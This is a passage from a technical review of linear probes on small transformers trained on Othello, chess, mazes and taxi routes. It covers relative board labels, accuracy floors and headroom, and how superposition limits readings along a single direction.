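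Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained an eight-layer model of the same shape and got almost the same results. With relative labels, their linear probes' accuracy rises from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% after the sixth. With absolute labels, it stays between 74.9% and 75.8% at every layer. Linear probes with relative labels also do slightly better than the best two-layer probe with absolute labels.

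Nanda and colleagues' probe correctly classifies 76.8% of squares as empty or occupied before the first layer's attention heads add their output, and 98.9% after. They traced this improvement to heads that copy each earlier move forward to later tokens. For a given move, the output of the best-matching head points almost directly away from the probe's "empty" direction for the square played, with an average cosine of −0.862. Nearly all of the gain from later layers must therefore come from telling the two players' discs apart.

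The attention heads also fit the relative encoding. Many of them attend either only to the moves of the player about to move or only to the opponent's. Hazineh and colleagues put nearly all the heads in the third and fourth layers of their model into one of these two groups.

The probe for newly flipped discs is harder to interpret. Few squares flip on any move, so a probe could have high accuracy just by labelling every square "not flipped". Nanda and colleagues therefore report an F1 score of 97.1%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of squares labelled flipped that did flip) and recall (the share of flipped squares that were labelled flipped). A program that updates a board after each move would need to know which discs flipped, since the flips are most of the difference between the old board and the new one. But a transformer can't update a board that way. Nanda and colleagues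 didn't expect to find this feature, and they treat it as a clue to a computation they had not yet worked out.

Late in the game, when the probes more often miss some squares at every layer, the network may not need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probes read the whole board correctly with the earliest at which the network's own output matrix, applied to the activation, ranked all the legal moves above the illegal ones. From about move 30, the moves were increasingly often right at an earlier layer than the board. This may be because most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler rule can find the moves without the full board. It is unclear whether the network does not fully compute the late board because it has such a rule, or learned the rule because the late board is too hard to compute.

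### Networks with a single layer

Hazineh and colleagues trained a series of smaller networks that help show how much depth a linear board needs. The networks had between one and eight layers, with either one or eight attention heads per layer, and were trained on more than 20 million random games. Even the smallest, with one layer and one head, chose a legal move in 94.9% of 29,500 predictions. The largest did so 99.9% of the time.

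Linear probes with relative labels worked on all of these networks. Accuracy at a given layer was similar whatever the total depth, so the board is about as readable in a one-layer network as it is after the first layer of the eight-layer network, where the probe scores 90.8%. At that accuracy, the probe gets about six of the 64 squares wrong on an average board. A network could hardly play legal moves 95% of the time by relying on a board with six mistakes, unless the mistakes fell mostly on squares that didn't matter. It may be using something else. When Hazineh and colleagues edited the board in their one-layer network, its moves did not change to match.

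One layer of attention can collect which squares have been played and by whom, without working out any chains of flips. If that information alone gets a probe most of the way to 90%, a score in this range is weak evidence that the network tracks the board.

### Scores above the floor

Garg fitted decoders to simple facts about the moves, without access to the network, to measure how accurately those facts alone predict the board. The decoders' accuracy is the floor, and Garg calls the gap between it and the 100% ceiling the headroom.

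More than one floor is reasonable, so Garg used three, each adding facts to the one before. The lowest uses only the move number and the square's position. The next adds whether one of the last four moves was on that square, who played it, and how far away the latest move was. The highest also includes whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did, and how long ago, which amounts to the board as it would look if discs never flipped.

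Garg fitted the decoders and the probes on the same positions, eight from each of 1,000 random games, and kept a fifth of the games for the final test. The network was the original Othello-GPT.

| | Black/white/empty | Mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Floor: move number and square | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Floor: recent moves added | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Floor: who placed each disc added | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.745 | 0.986 |
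| Headroom recovered above highest floor | −30% | 92% |
| Non-linear probe | 0.892 | 0.985 |
| Headroom recovered above highest floor | 45% | 92% |

The linear probe for black and white scores below the highest floor, which is the score from recording who played where and ignoring flips. Even the 79.6% that Li and colleagues reported would only just reach that floor. With relative labels, the linear probe recovers 92% of the headroom above it. Because the floor leaves out only the flips, this gain must come from information about flips.

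The comparison is slightly unfair to the linear probe, because the decoders behind the highest floor are not linear. Garg therefore repeated it with only linear decoders, which lowered the floors to 0.762 for absolute colours and 0.803 for relative ones. The drop is larger for absolute colours, probably because the decoder's input records who placed a disc relative to the player about to move, and converting that to black or white requires the same exclusive-or. The probe for absolute colours still scores below its floor, and the probe for relative colours recovers 93% of the headroom.

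Another test in the same paper gives a probe both the list of who placed what and the network's activation. When the probe predicts black and white, adding the activation changes accuracy by −0.001, so the activation provides no linearly readable information beyond what is in the list. When the probe predicts mine and yours, adding the activation raises accuracy from 0.808 to 0.989.

The 45% for the non-linear probe on absolute colours is probably too low. Garg trained on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than the original work used, and describes the results as lower bounds. If the 98.3% that Li and colleagues report for their best two-layer probe held on Garg's test games, it would recover about nine tenths of the headroom. So Li and colleagues had sound evidence that the activations contain the board, but they were wrong to infer a non-linear code from the poor linear scores.

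The one-layer networks score 90.8%, about halfway from the floor of 81% to the ceiling. A single layer therefore seems to capture some of the effects of flipping, but much less than eight layers do.

All of these percentages depend on the floor. Garg acknowledges that a decoder with some rule of thumb for flips would set a higher floor. If such a decoder reached 0.90, the relative probe would still recover 86% of what remained, so the main finding doesn't depend on the exact floor chosen.

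### Wrong label or non-linear code

Nanda and colleagues see the episode as an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. People see the board in terms of black and white, and a probe can only be tested on the labels people give it. A linear probe may fail because the network lacks the information, stores it non-linearly, or stores a different property from which the label has to be computed. For Othello, the two-layer probe succeeded, which ruled out the first explanation but didn't distinguish between the other two.

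If researchers may keep changing the labels until a linear probe works, they can call almost any representation linear. Nanda and colleagues raise a version of this objection themselves. Suppose a network computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron that holds the square of the distance between them. One can call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The second description may be more natural, since Newton's law uses the square.

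The objection has little force in Othello. Converting black and white to mine and yours requires only knowing whose turn it is. That is one bit for the whole board and doesn't indicate which discs have flipped, so the relabelling can't have given the probe the answer. The relative labels were suggested by a neuron whose activity made no sense in terms of black and white, rather than chosen to improve a probe's results, and they also fit attention heads that hadn't been used to choose them. A relabelling that required replaying the game would be much more suspect.

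Nanda's first test is useful when the right label is unknown. He kept the old labels, split the positions by a variable he thought might be interfering, and fitted a separate linear probe to each part. If the separate probes succeed where the joint one failed, and their directions are nearly opposite, the label is probably an exclusive-or of that variable and something the network stores linearly. Without a candidate variable, the test can't be run, and a failed linear probe could mean either that the label is wrong or that the network doesn't store the information linearly.

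## Chess, mazes and city streets

When Nanda split the Othello positions by whose turn it was, a linear probe could tell black discs from white almost perfectly. Karvonen used the same split in the probes for the two networks trained on human chess games.

### Chess pieces and player strength

A chess square has 13 possible states, because it is either empty or holds one of six kinds of piece in one of two colours. For every layer and square, Karvonen fitted a 512 × 13 matrix of weights. One set of 64 probes covers the activations at White's moves, and a second set covers those at Black's. Within a set, "white pawn" and "my pawn" are the same label, so the exclusive-or that made the first Othello probes fail cannot arise. This also means that high scores can't show whether the chess network stores colours as relative (mine or theirs) or absolute (white or black). Testing that would require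 fitting a joint probe to both players' moves or comparing the directions in the two sets.

| Network | Best layer | Squares correct | Squares correct, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 6 | 99.1% | 75.0% |
| 16 layers | 12 | 99.6% | 74.7% |

The probes were trained on 10,000 games and tested on another 10,000, and none of these games were in the networks' training data. A probe with 99.6% accuracy misclassifies about one square in every four boards.

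For the 16-layer network, the lowest F1 score among the 13 states is 0.983, for the opponent's king. The separate scores matter because at least half the squares are empty throughout a game, so a high average could hide poor readings of the rarer pieces. With random weights, the scores for pieces lie between 0.47 and 0.67, and the score for empty squares is 0.82.

A random network is a fairly weak comparison, as it was in Othello. The notation records where each piece lands, so tracking the board only requires working out which piece moved and treating its old square as empty. A floor like Garg's would record the latest piece to land on each square and leave a decoder to guess which pieces have since moved off. Karvonen gives no such floor, so how much of the score comes from tracking the game is less certain than in Othello.

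Hazineh and colleagues found that the Othello board was about equally readable at a given layer, regardless of how many layers came after it. In chess, however, the deeper network takes until layer 12 to match what the shallower one has at layer 6. Karvonen had expected a network to compute the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move. Both chess networks instead reach their best score three quarters of the way through, so the best layer number in one network is a poor guide to where to probe in another.

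Karvonen suspected that the Othello network trained on championship games scored poorly because it had too few games to learn from, and trained the chess network on about 120 times as many. Probes can evidently read the board from a network trained on human games. But chess pieces keep their colour, which makes the board easier to track, so the comparison can't prove that more championship games would have raised the Othello network's scores.

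Probes were also used to predict the players' strength, which chess sites measure with an Elo rating calculated from a player's results. The networks are not given ratings. Karvonen first used a regression to predict White's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35, and the average error was 150 points. Even a random network had an average error of only 215, because most of the games were between players rated 1550 to 1900 and a guess near the middle of that range is usually close.

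A classification task separated the networks better. Probes distinguishing players below 1550 from those above 2050 were right 90.5% of the time for the 16-layer network and 88.6% for the 8-layer one, against 69.3% and 70.2% with random weights. The random-weight results imply that some of a player's strength must be visible in shallow properties of the text, perhaps the choice of opening. The highest possible accuracy is unknown, since a few dozen moves do not determine anyone's rating. The probe does respond sensibly to bad play, labelling 99.4% of games that began with 20 random moves as low-skill.

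Linear probes read player skill best at the last layer, much later than they best read the board. Karvonen hypothesizes that the network computes the board state and some candidate moves while separately estimating skill, and that the skill estimate then affects which candidate it favours.

### Which cells connect

In the maze tasks, Ivanitskiy and colleagues probed for walls, trying to read the whole maze from the activation at a single token, which marks the start of the path. This token is the last in the prompt, so attention can bring it information from every connection in the list. Each cell has four probes, one per side, and a reading above 0.5 counts as a wall.

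The best network that Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained, called jirpy, has 12 layers and 9.6 million parameters. Probes read the maze's walls from it most accurately at layer 2, and accuracy declines after that. Of the many other networks they trained, those that solved mazes well and had probe scores above 90% showed a similar pattern, with four fifths most readable at layer 2 and the rest at layer 3. Probe scores for networks that solved mazes poorly never passed 80%. Some networks solved mazes well even though the probes could not read the maze from them.

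Part of the score comes free, because the outer walls are always there. Consider a 6×6 maze whose passages join all 36 cells without loops. It has 144 probes, of which 24 read outer walls. Inside, there are 60 pairs of neighbouring cells, 35 of them connected, and two probes read each pair. Someone who always answers "wall" at the edge and "passage" everywhere else is right on

$$\frac{24 + 2\times 35}{144} \approx 65\%$$

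of the probes. A score of 90% would close about 71% of the gap between that floor and a perfect reading.

The labels also require less computation than an Othello board does, because a passage exists if the prompt lists it and no later token changes that. The network still has to track which cells are paired. For example, four cells in a square could have two horizontal passages in one maze and two vertical passages in another. Each list mentions every cell exactly once, so a network that only counted cells could not tell the mazes apart.

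*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* traces how two other networks pair connected cells. Both have six layers, 512 dimensions and about 19 million parameters, and they solve 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. In the prompt, a semicolon follows each connection, with the second cell one token back and the first cell three tokens back. At each semicolon, heads in the first layer attend to those two tokens and copy information about both cells there, so the layer's output at that semicolon holds one connection. In one of the networks, nicknamed Stan, the heads divide the cells as if they were coloured like a chessboard, with neighbours in opposite colours. One head mostly handles the cells of one colour, and two others mostly handle the rest.

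Using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, the researchers found that the two networks store the maze's connections differently. In the network nicknamed Terry, one direction per connection is enough to tell almost perfectly whether the connection is present. In Stan, this takes two directions, one specific to the connection and another that is active for all connections. The networks differ mainly in how they receive the order of the tokens. Stan learns a vector for each place in the sequence and adds it to the token's embedding, and the researchers speculate that it fails to fully separate information about order from information about the maze. They also say that the use of two directions caused earlier failures to edit such networks along a single probe direction.

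Linear probes don't clearly recover the maze from the path-start token in a smaller network that Ivanitskiy and colleagues call hallway. It learned from mazes without forks, where only the first step of a path requires a choice and the rest follows a corridor. One of its attention heads attends mainly to cells one step along the path from the current one. A network that looks up the next cell this way doesn't need to gather the whole maze at one token. So a probe can fail because the label is wrong, the code is non-linear, or researchers looked at the wrong token.

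Linear probes become able to decode maze walls from jirpy, a maze-solving transformer, during the same stretches of training in which its maze-solving improves most. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call this suggestive but incomplete evidence that the network uses the information the probes decode.

### Locating a taxi

A taxi has only one position at a time, but Beckmann and colleagues also read several other things from TaxiGPT. The table gives their results for the large network trained on random walks.

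| What is read | Layer | Score on held-out data | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current intersection, nearest mean | 18 | 99.7% | none at this layer |
| Current intersection, fitted probe | 18 | 98.1% | none at this layer |
| Latitude and longitude | 6 | $R^2$ of 0.988 for both | 0.534 and 0.474 with random weights |
| Next intersection for a given move | 15 | 89.2% | 0.03% with shuffled targets |
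| Bearing to the destination | 16 | median error 18.1° | 90° by chance |

Vafa and colleagues report that a linear probe on the last layer identified the current intersection with 99% accuracy in the trained network and 10% in an untrained one. Nearest-mean decoding was consistently accurate across intersections. Of the 4,497 in the held-out rides, it read 89.5% correctly every time, and it read the worst one correctly 77.8% of the time. After layer 18, nearest-mean decoding gets worse while the fitted probe stays accurate. A likely reason is that later layers add other information to the activation, which a fitted probe can learn to cancel and nearest-mean decoding can't.

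Beckmann and colleagues predicted coordinates from the intersections' difference-of-means directions rather than from single activations. They fitted a ridge regression to 80% of the intersections and tested it on the other 20%. This partly answers the worry that the regression itself could supply the street plan, because the fit excludes the locations of the test intersections, which must be predicted from how their directions relate to those of the other intersections.

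Even the random network explains about half the variance here. Without training, an intersection's average activation still reflects the tokens that tend to occur in rides through it, and rides through neighbouring intersections share many origins and destinations. The trained network explains 97% to 98% of the variance that the random one leaves unexplained. An intersection picked at random usually has neighbours in the training set, so a harder test would leave out a whole district, much as Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole countries.

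An $R^2$ of 0.988 also leaves a typical error of about $\sqrt{0.012} \approx 11\%$ of the coordinates' standard deviation, or several blocks on an island some 20 km long. The coordinates therefore give only an intersection's approximate location, while nearest-mean decoding identifies the intersection itself.

Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the activations represent streets as well as intersections by fitting eight linear maps, one for each compass move. Each linear map takes the current activation and predicts the direction that represents the intersection the move would reach. The answer is the intersection whose direction is closest to the prediction. They excluded a quarter of the starting intersections from the fit, so the linear maps couldn't memorise where the streets from those intersections lead, and they also tested legal moves that the taxi did not make. The same closest-direction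 method identified the current intersection 99.3% of the time, so most of the errors on the next intersection come from predicting the move rather than from misidentifying the current intersection.

Legal moves are easier to read. A linear probe fitted to 80% of the intersection directions finds the legal moves at the remaining 20% with an F1 score of 0.989 at layer 18. At layer 31, applying the network's output matrix to an intersection's average activation gives exactly the legal moves for 99.4% of intersections.

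### A compass needs two directions

A taxi that follows legal streets still has to head for its destination. The bearing to the goal is an angle, and angles wrap around: 359° and 1° are almost the same heading. If a network stored the bearing as one number along one direction, these two headings would be at opposite ends, and halfway between them would be 180°, due south. A circle avoids this. Let the bearing $\theta$, measured clockwise from north, place the activation at

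$$r(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$$

in some plane. A reading along a single direction at angle $\phi$ in that plane gives $r\cos(\theta-\phi)$, which has the same value for bearings equally far to either side of $\phi$. Along the north direction, a goal at 60° and a goal at 300° both read $0.5r$, although one is to the east and the other to the west. A second reading at right angles gives $0.87r$ for the first and $-0.87r$ for the second, which settles the matter.

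Beckmann and colleagues found the plane by averaging. They sorted states into 16 bins by bearing and computed a mean activation $\mu_b$ for each, after subtracting the average for the taxi's current intersection. Without that subtraction, the averages would pick up location as well, because a taxi at the southern tip of the island nearly always has its goal to the north. They then added up the bin means twice, weighting each by the cosine of its bin's central bearing $\theta_b$ for one axis, $u$, and by the sine for the other, $w$. With each $\mu_b$ measured from the mean of all 16,

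$$u = \sum_b \mu_b\cos\theta_b \quad\text{and}\quad w = \sum_b \mu_b\sin\theta_b.$$

After scaling both axes to unit length, the researchers projected each new activation onto them and took the angle of the resulting point. On held-out rides, half the readings were within 18.1° of the true bearing, less than half the 45° between neighbouring compass moves. As with Nanda's neuron in Othello, the idea for this label came from inside the network, after an exploratory sparse autoencoder revealed features that responded to the goal's bearing.

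Both readings are weighted sums, so a linear probe can still read the compass. But someone who looked for a single "goal is to the north" direction would find one, see it score well, and miss that it doesn't distinguish east from west. The network might even score the move north using that direction alone, since $\cos(\theta-\phi)$ is highest when the goal lies straight ahead and falls off equally on both sides.

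The compass also shows that directions can overlap without crowding. If the 16 bearing bins lie on a perfect circle, the directions for neighbouring bins are 22.5° apart and have a cosine of 0.92. Treated as separate features, they would look badly entangled, but they overlap because the headings are similar, and adding dimensions would not reduce the overlap.

### Shortest paths and random walks

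Beckmann and colleagues applied the same readings to taxi networks trained on other data. In the table, an intersection counts as reliably decoded if the nearest-mean reading is right at least 90% of the time. Each figure comes from the layer where it is highest.

| Training data | Layers × dimensions | Tokens seen in training | Intersections reliably decoded | Next intersection correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
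| Shortest paths | 12 × 768 | not stated | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 48 × 1,600 | 8.4 billion | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 48 × 1,600 | 4.7 billion | 99.6% | 89.2% |
| Random walks | 48 × 384 | 28.4 billion | 99.7% | 81.9% |

The shortest-path network is much smaller than the large random-walk network (89 million parameters against 1.5 billion), so comparing the two proves little on its own. The noisy-path network is a better comparison because it has exactly the same shape as the large random-walk network and was trained on more tokens in total. Even so, probes can reliably decode few of its intersections.

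The smaller number of different tokens it saw, about 1.7 billion repeated five times, doesn't seem to be the explanation either. Beckmann and colleagues probed a 384-dimensional network while training it on random walks. After 10,000 steps of 256 sequences with 256 tokens each, or roughly 0.66 billion tokens, they could already reliably decode 71.1% of its intersections. The kind of route appears to matter more than the amount of data or the size of the network.

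The shortest-path networks still encode the taxi's position despite the low percentages. Vafa and colleagues fitted linear probes to the last layer of the same two networks and read the current intersection with 91% and 92% accuracy. They averaged over examples, which is more lenient than requiring 90% at each intersection, but the choice of probe also matters. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path network, Beckmann and colleagues got 92.3% from a fitted probe and 53.9% from difference-of-means directions. The position is mixed with enough other variation that class averages often fail to identify it.

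It does seem less orderly. Linear maps tested at places left out of their fit identified the current intersection 50.3% of the time on the shortest-path network and 33.2% on the noisy-path one, against more than 99% on the random-walk networks. This partly explains the low scores for the next intersection, since a linear map that can't locate the taxi is unlikely to locate its next stop.

One possible reason is that the origin and destination of a shortest path nearly determine the whole route, so a network could predict many turns from those two tokens and the number of moves so far, with little need to track the taxi's location. On a random walk, many turns are possible at each step, and predicting which ones are legal requires that location.

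Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello when they tested whether a network predicts the same continuations after two openings that lead to the same board. The network trained on random games did well, but the one trained on championship games failed on most pairs. Karvonen's chess networks are the exception. They learned from games people were trying to win, yet probes can still read their boards almost perfectly. Training on purposeful moves may do no harm if the data covers enough different positions, and 16 million games by players of mixed strength probably cover far more than 140,000 championship games do.

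## Why overlapping directions trouble a single reading

The mixing that spoiled the class averages in the shortest-path taxi network can affect any reading along a single direction. When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, some feature directions must overlap.

### More features than dimensions

Suppose a layer has $D$ dimensions, and let the directions $v_1, \dots, v_m$ of its $m$ features be the columns of a matrix $V$. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) says the layer has superposition if $V^\top V$ has no inverse. This happens exactly when at least one direction is a weighted sum of the others, which is always the case if $m > D$. Two directions 30° apart in a plane overlap a good deal but don't meet this definition.

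*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by overlap instead. Under its definition, a set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps at least one other in the set and some decoder can recover every feature's value to a chosen accuracy. Shi and colleagues point out that a set with no more features than dimensions can meet both conditions.

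Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to find out when a network benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions. Each network compresses a list of feature values $x$ to $h = Vx$ and is trained to reconstruct the list as $\mathrm{ReLU}(V^\top h + b)$. Some features count for more in the loss than others. With five features and two dimensions, the result depends on how sparse the features are, meaning how often they are zero. When they are rarely zero, the network gives each of the two most important features its own dimension and drops the other three. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, the network stores four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five in directions that form a pentagon.

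The loss for an input with a single active feature of value 1 explains why. Summed over the features that could be the active one, it is

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\|v_i\|^2+b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_j\cdot v_i+b_j)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. Representing more features lowers the first sum, and letting their directions overlap can raise the second. But the ReLU makes a negative overlap cost nothing, and a negative $b_j$ can also remove a small positive one. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31 and all other pairs have one of −0.81, so the network only has to filter out the neighbours. Inputs with several active features are harder because their interference adds up. Sparsity makes such inputs rare.

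Shi and colleagues work through a small case in which two features are each on independently with probability $p$ and share one dimension as $h = a_1 - a_2$. Reading $a_1$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $a_2$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ fails only when both are on, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$ in total. Storing one feature and always treating the other as off has an expected squared error of $p$. For $p = 0.05$, the expected error is 0.005 when the features share the dimension and 0.05 when one is dropped.

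The game-trained networks differ in how sparse their features are. Othello squares are not sparse features, since about half of them hold a disc in an average position. A taxi's possible intersections are very sparse, because the taxi is at exactly one of them at any time. Elhage and colleagues also warn that it is very unclear which of their results from toy networks carry over to real ones.

### What a reading picks up

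Suppose the activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the value $a_j$ of its feature:

$$h = \sum_j a_j v_j.$$

A reading along a direction $w$ that is meant for feature $i$ then gives

$$w\cdot h = a_i\,(w\cdot v_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} a_j\,(w\cdot v_j).$$

The first term is the signal and the terms in the sum are the interference, which Shi and colleagues call cross-talk. If the activation contains noise $\xi$ that no feature accounts for, the reading also includes $w\cdot\xi$. A feature interferes only if it is active and its direction is not perpendicular to $w$.

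For example, take two features with the directions $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Reading along $v_1$ gives $a_1 + 0.6a_2$, so feature 2 adds 0.6 to the reading whenever it is on with value 1. Reading along $w = (1, -0.75)$ gives

$$a_1(1) + a_2(0.6 - 0.75\times 0.8) = a_1,$$

with no interference at all. However, this $w$ has length 1.25, so it turns noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each coordinate into noise of $1.25\sigma$ in the reading. For two unit vectors at an angle $\theta$, the required length is $1/\sin\theta$. It rises to 2.3 when their cosine is 0.9 and to 7.1 when it is 0.99.

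Adding a third feature with the direction $v_3 = (-0.6, 0.8)$ makes it impossible to isolate $a_1$ with a single linear reading. The reading $w$ would have to be perpendicular to both $v_2$ and $v_3$. But $v_2 - v_3 = 1.2\,v_1$, so $w$ would also be perpendicular to $v_1$ and couldn't detect feature 1. The table shows the values of the two readings when each feature is either 0 or 1.

| Features on | Activation | Reading along $v_1$ | Reading along $w$ |
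|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| 1 and 2 | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 1.6) | 0 | −1.2 |
| 1 and 3 | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (1, 1.6) | 1 | −0.2 |

### The objection

The case against trusting a reading along one direction has four steps:

1. Networks store features along overlapping directions.
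2. A reading along one direction therefore mixes the wanted feature with others.
3. A fitted probe suppresses only the interference that occurs in its training data, and it also exploits the correlations between features there.
4. Its output can therefore mislead when features occur in other combinations.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) emphasize this case. They argue that researchers often confuse the claim that a network stores features as directions with the claim that a weighted sum can recover them. They test the second claim on data in which features 1 and 2 occur together, as do features 2 and 3, but features 1 and 3 occur together only after training.

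The table can be split the same way. Suppose a probe's training data contain the first six rows. A probe that reads along $w$ and classifies feature 1 as present whenever the result exceeds 0.5 gets all six right, and would also be right on any number of held-out examples of the same kinds. When features 1 and 3 first occur together, the reading is −0.2, so the probe wrongly classifies feature 1 as absent.

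Refitting the probe on all eight rows doesn't help, because it would need a negative first weight to report feature 1 for (0.4, 0.8) but not for (0.6, 0.8), and a positive first weight to report it for (1, 0) but not for (0, 0). The eight activations are all different, though, so a non-linear decoder could still distinguish them if there is little noise.

Whether a new combination of features causes an error depends on the directions involved. Barin-Pacela and colleagues write that a probe that is perfect on its training distribution "will fail" on new combinations, which is too strong as a general rule. If the training data had left out features 2 and 3 together instead, the probe along $w$ would have given −1.2 for that pair, correctly indicating that feature 1 was absent.

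### Separating independent directions

A reading can isolate one feature even when feature directions overlap, as long as those directions are linearly independent. In that case $V^\top V$ is invertible, and each column of $V(V^\top V)^{-1}$ is a reading direction for one feature, perpendicular to the directions of all the others. The direction $(1, -0.75)$ is an example.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, a separate paper from Garg's on floors, call $v_i$ a feature's representation vector and the direction used to read it a probe vector. They show that the two can have surprisingly little in common. In a simplified version of their construction, take unit vectors $c_1, \dots, c_m$, $p$ and $q$, all perpendicular to one another. Store feature $i$ along $c_i + 3p$ and read it along $c_i + 3q$. Then

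$$(c_i + 3q)\cdot(c_j + 3p) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } i = j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

so every reading is exact. Yet the representation vectors of any two features have a cosine of 0.9, while a feature's own representation and probe vectors have a cosine of only 0.1. Garg and colleagues use vectors that are only nearly perpendicular, which lets the construction store more features than dimensions, with small errors.

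High cosines between feature directions are therefore weak evidence that a fitted probe mixes the features. But the construction needs long vectors. The probe vectors in the example have length $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, and amplify noise in proportion. Garg and colleagues also prove that if all the vectors have length 1 and the readings are nearly exact, each feature's probe vector must nearly match its direction, and the directions of different features must be nearly perpendicular.

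Exact separation is impossible when the $m$ features outnumber the $D$ dimensions and can vary independently. The table of products $w_i\cdot v_j$ would need ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which requires rank $m$, but its rank is at most $D$. For uncorrelated features of variance 1 and no noise, Shi and colleagues show that even the best linear readings leave a total squared error of at least $m - D$. Reading each feature along its own unit-length direction leaves at least $m(m-D)/D$. For three features in two dimensions, these minimums are 1 and 1.5, out of a total variance of 3.

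A reading that cancels every other feature works for any combination of those features. But researchers have to know all the directions to construct one. They can fit a probe without knowing the directions, but fitting does not train the probe to cancel a feature that never varies in its training data.

### Thresholds and rare features

A board probe only has to put the activations on the correct side of a threshold, not recover a feature's exact value, so it can tolerate some interference. With just the first two features in the example, reading along $v_1$ gives 0 or 0.6 when feature 1 is off and 1 or 1.6 when it is on. A threshold of 0.8 therefore always classifies feature 1 correctly, even when feature 2 adds 0.6 to the reading.

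Suppose all feature directions have length 1, no two have a cosine larger than $\mu$ in magnitude, and at most $k$ features are on at once, each with value 1. Reading along a feature's own direction then gives at least $1-(k-1)\mu$ when it is on and at most $k\mu$ when it is off. One threshold separates the two cases if

$$(2k-1)\mu < 1.$$

If only one feature is ever on at a time, any $\mu$ below 1 will do.

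Decoding can identify the correct answer even when weighted sums recover the exact values poorly. If the taxi visits all 4,580 intersections equally often, weighted sums of the 1,600 dimensions could explain on average at most about 35% of the variance in whether it is at each one. Nearest-mean decoding still picks the right intersection 99.7% of the time.

Interference also adds less error on average when the interfering feature is rare. If feature 2 is on with probability $p$, reading along $v_1$ and subtracting the average interference gives a mean squared error of $0.36\,p(1-p) + \sigma^2$. Cancelling feature 2 completely gives $1.5625\,\sigma^2$. When feature 2 is on 5% of the time, the first method has the lower error if $\sigma$ exceeds 0.17. When it is on half the time, $\sigma$ has to exceed 0.4. But the average error includes all the inputs without feature 2. If feature 2 is rare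 and later becomes more common in the probe's inputs, the average error will rise even though the probe's weights haven't changed.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) make the same point about networks in general in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Sparsity keeps interference manageable on natural inputs because most feature values are zero, but someone can construct inputs that activate combinations of features never found in natural data.

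### How many features fit in a given width

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a layer needs for linear readings to work on every sparse combination of features. They require

$$\left|\,w_i\cdot\sum_j a_j v_j - a_i\right| < \varepsilon$$

for every feature $i$ and every choice of values between −1 and 1 with at most $k$ of them non-zero. The same directions must serve for all combinations, but both the representation and probe vectors can be chosen freely. At a fixed error $\varepsilon$, they prove that a width of order $k^2\log m$ is enough and that the width must be at least of order

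$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}.$$

The lower bound requires $\varepsilon > \sqrt5\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt m$. Because the number of features appears only inside a logarithm, a layer can store exponentially more features than it has dimensions as long as few are active at once.

The factor $k^2$ comes from the worst case, in which all $k$ active features shift a reading the same way. Each overlap must then stay below $\varepsilon/k$. Since $m$ random directions in $D$ dimensions overlap by up to about $\sqrt{(\log m)/D}$, $D$ has to grow as $k^2\log m$. The lower bound shows that carefully chosen directions can't improve on this by much.

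The same limit applies to yes-or-no readings. Garg and colleagues also consider features that are 0 or 1 and require only that a threshold classify each feature correctly in every combination of at most $k$ active features. For $k < \sqrt m$, the minimum width is of the same order as before. Adding a constant and applying an increasing function such as the sigmoid makes no difference, because a threshold on the result is equivalent to a threshold on the weighted sum. Thresholds therefore no longer provide leeway when many features are active at once and all combinations can occur.

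Non-linear decoders need fewer dimensions than linear ones. Results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse lists of numbers from a few weighted sums, show that when $k$ of $m$ features are active, a width of order $k\log(m/k)$ is enough to recover their values exactly. The decoder searches for the list with the smallest total absolute value that could have produced the activation. For a million features with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues put the required width at about 920 dimensions for a non-linear decoder and 20,000 for a linear one. A typical transformer has 4,096, which would be enough only for the non-linear decoder.

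These figures are rough because the formulas contain unknown constants, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues in effect set to 1. Their example also lies outside the stated range of the lower bound for values. With $k = 100$ and $m = 10^6$, $\varepsilon$ must exceed 2.2, but the values never exceed 1. The lower bound for yes-or-no readings does apply, since 100 is less than $\sqrt{10^6} = 1{,}000$.

A reader who doesn't need a guarantee for every combination can manage with much less width. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes the set of active features first and then draws all the feature directions at random. Interference from different features then tends to cancel and grows as $\sqrt k$ instead of $k$. Without noise, all the errors stay below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

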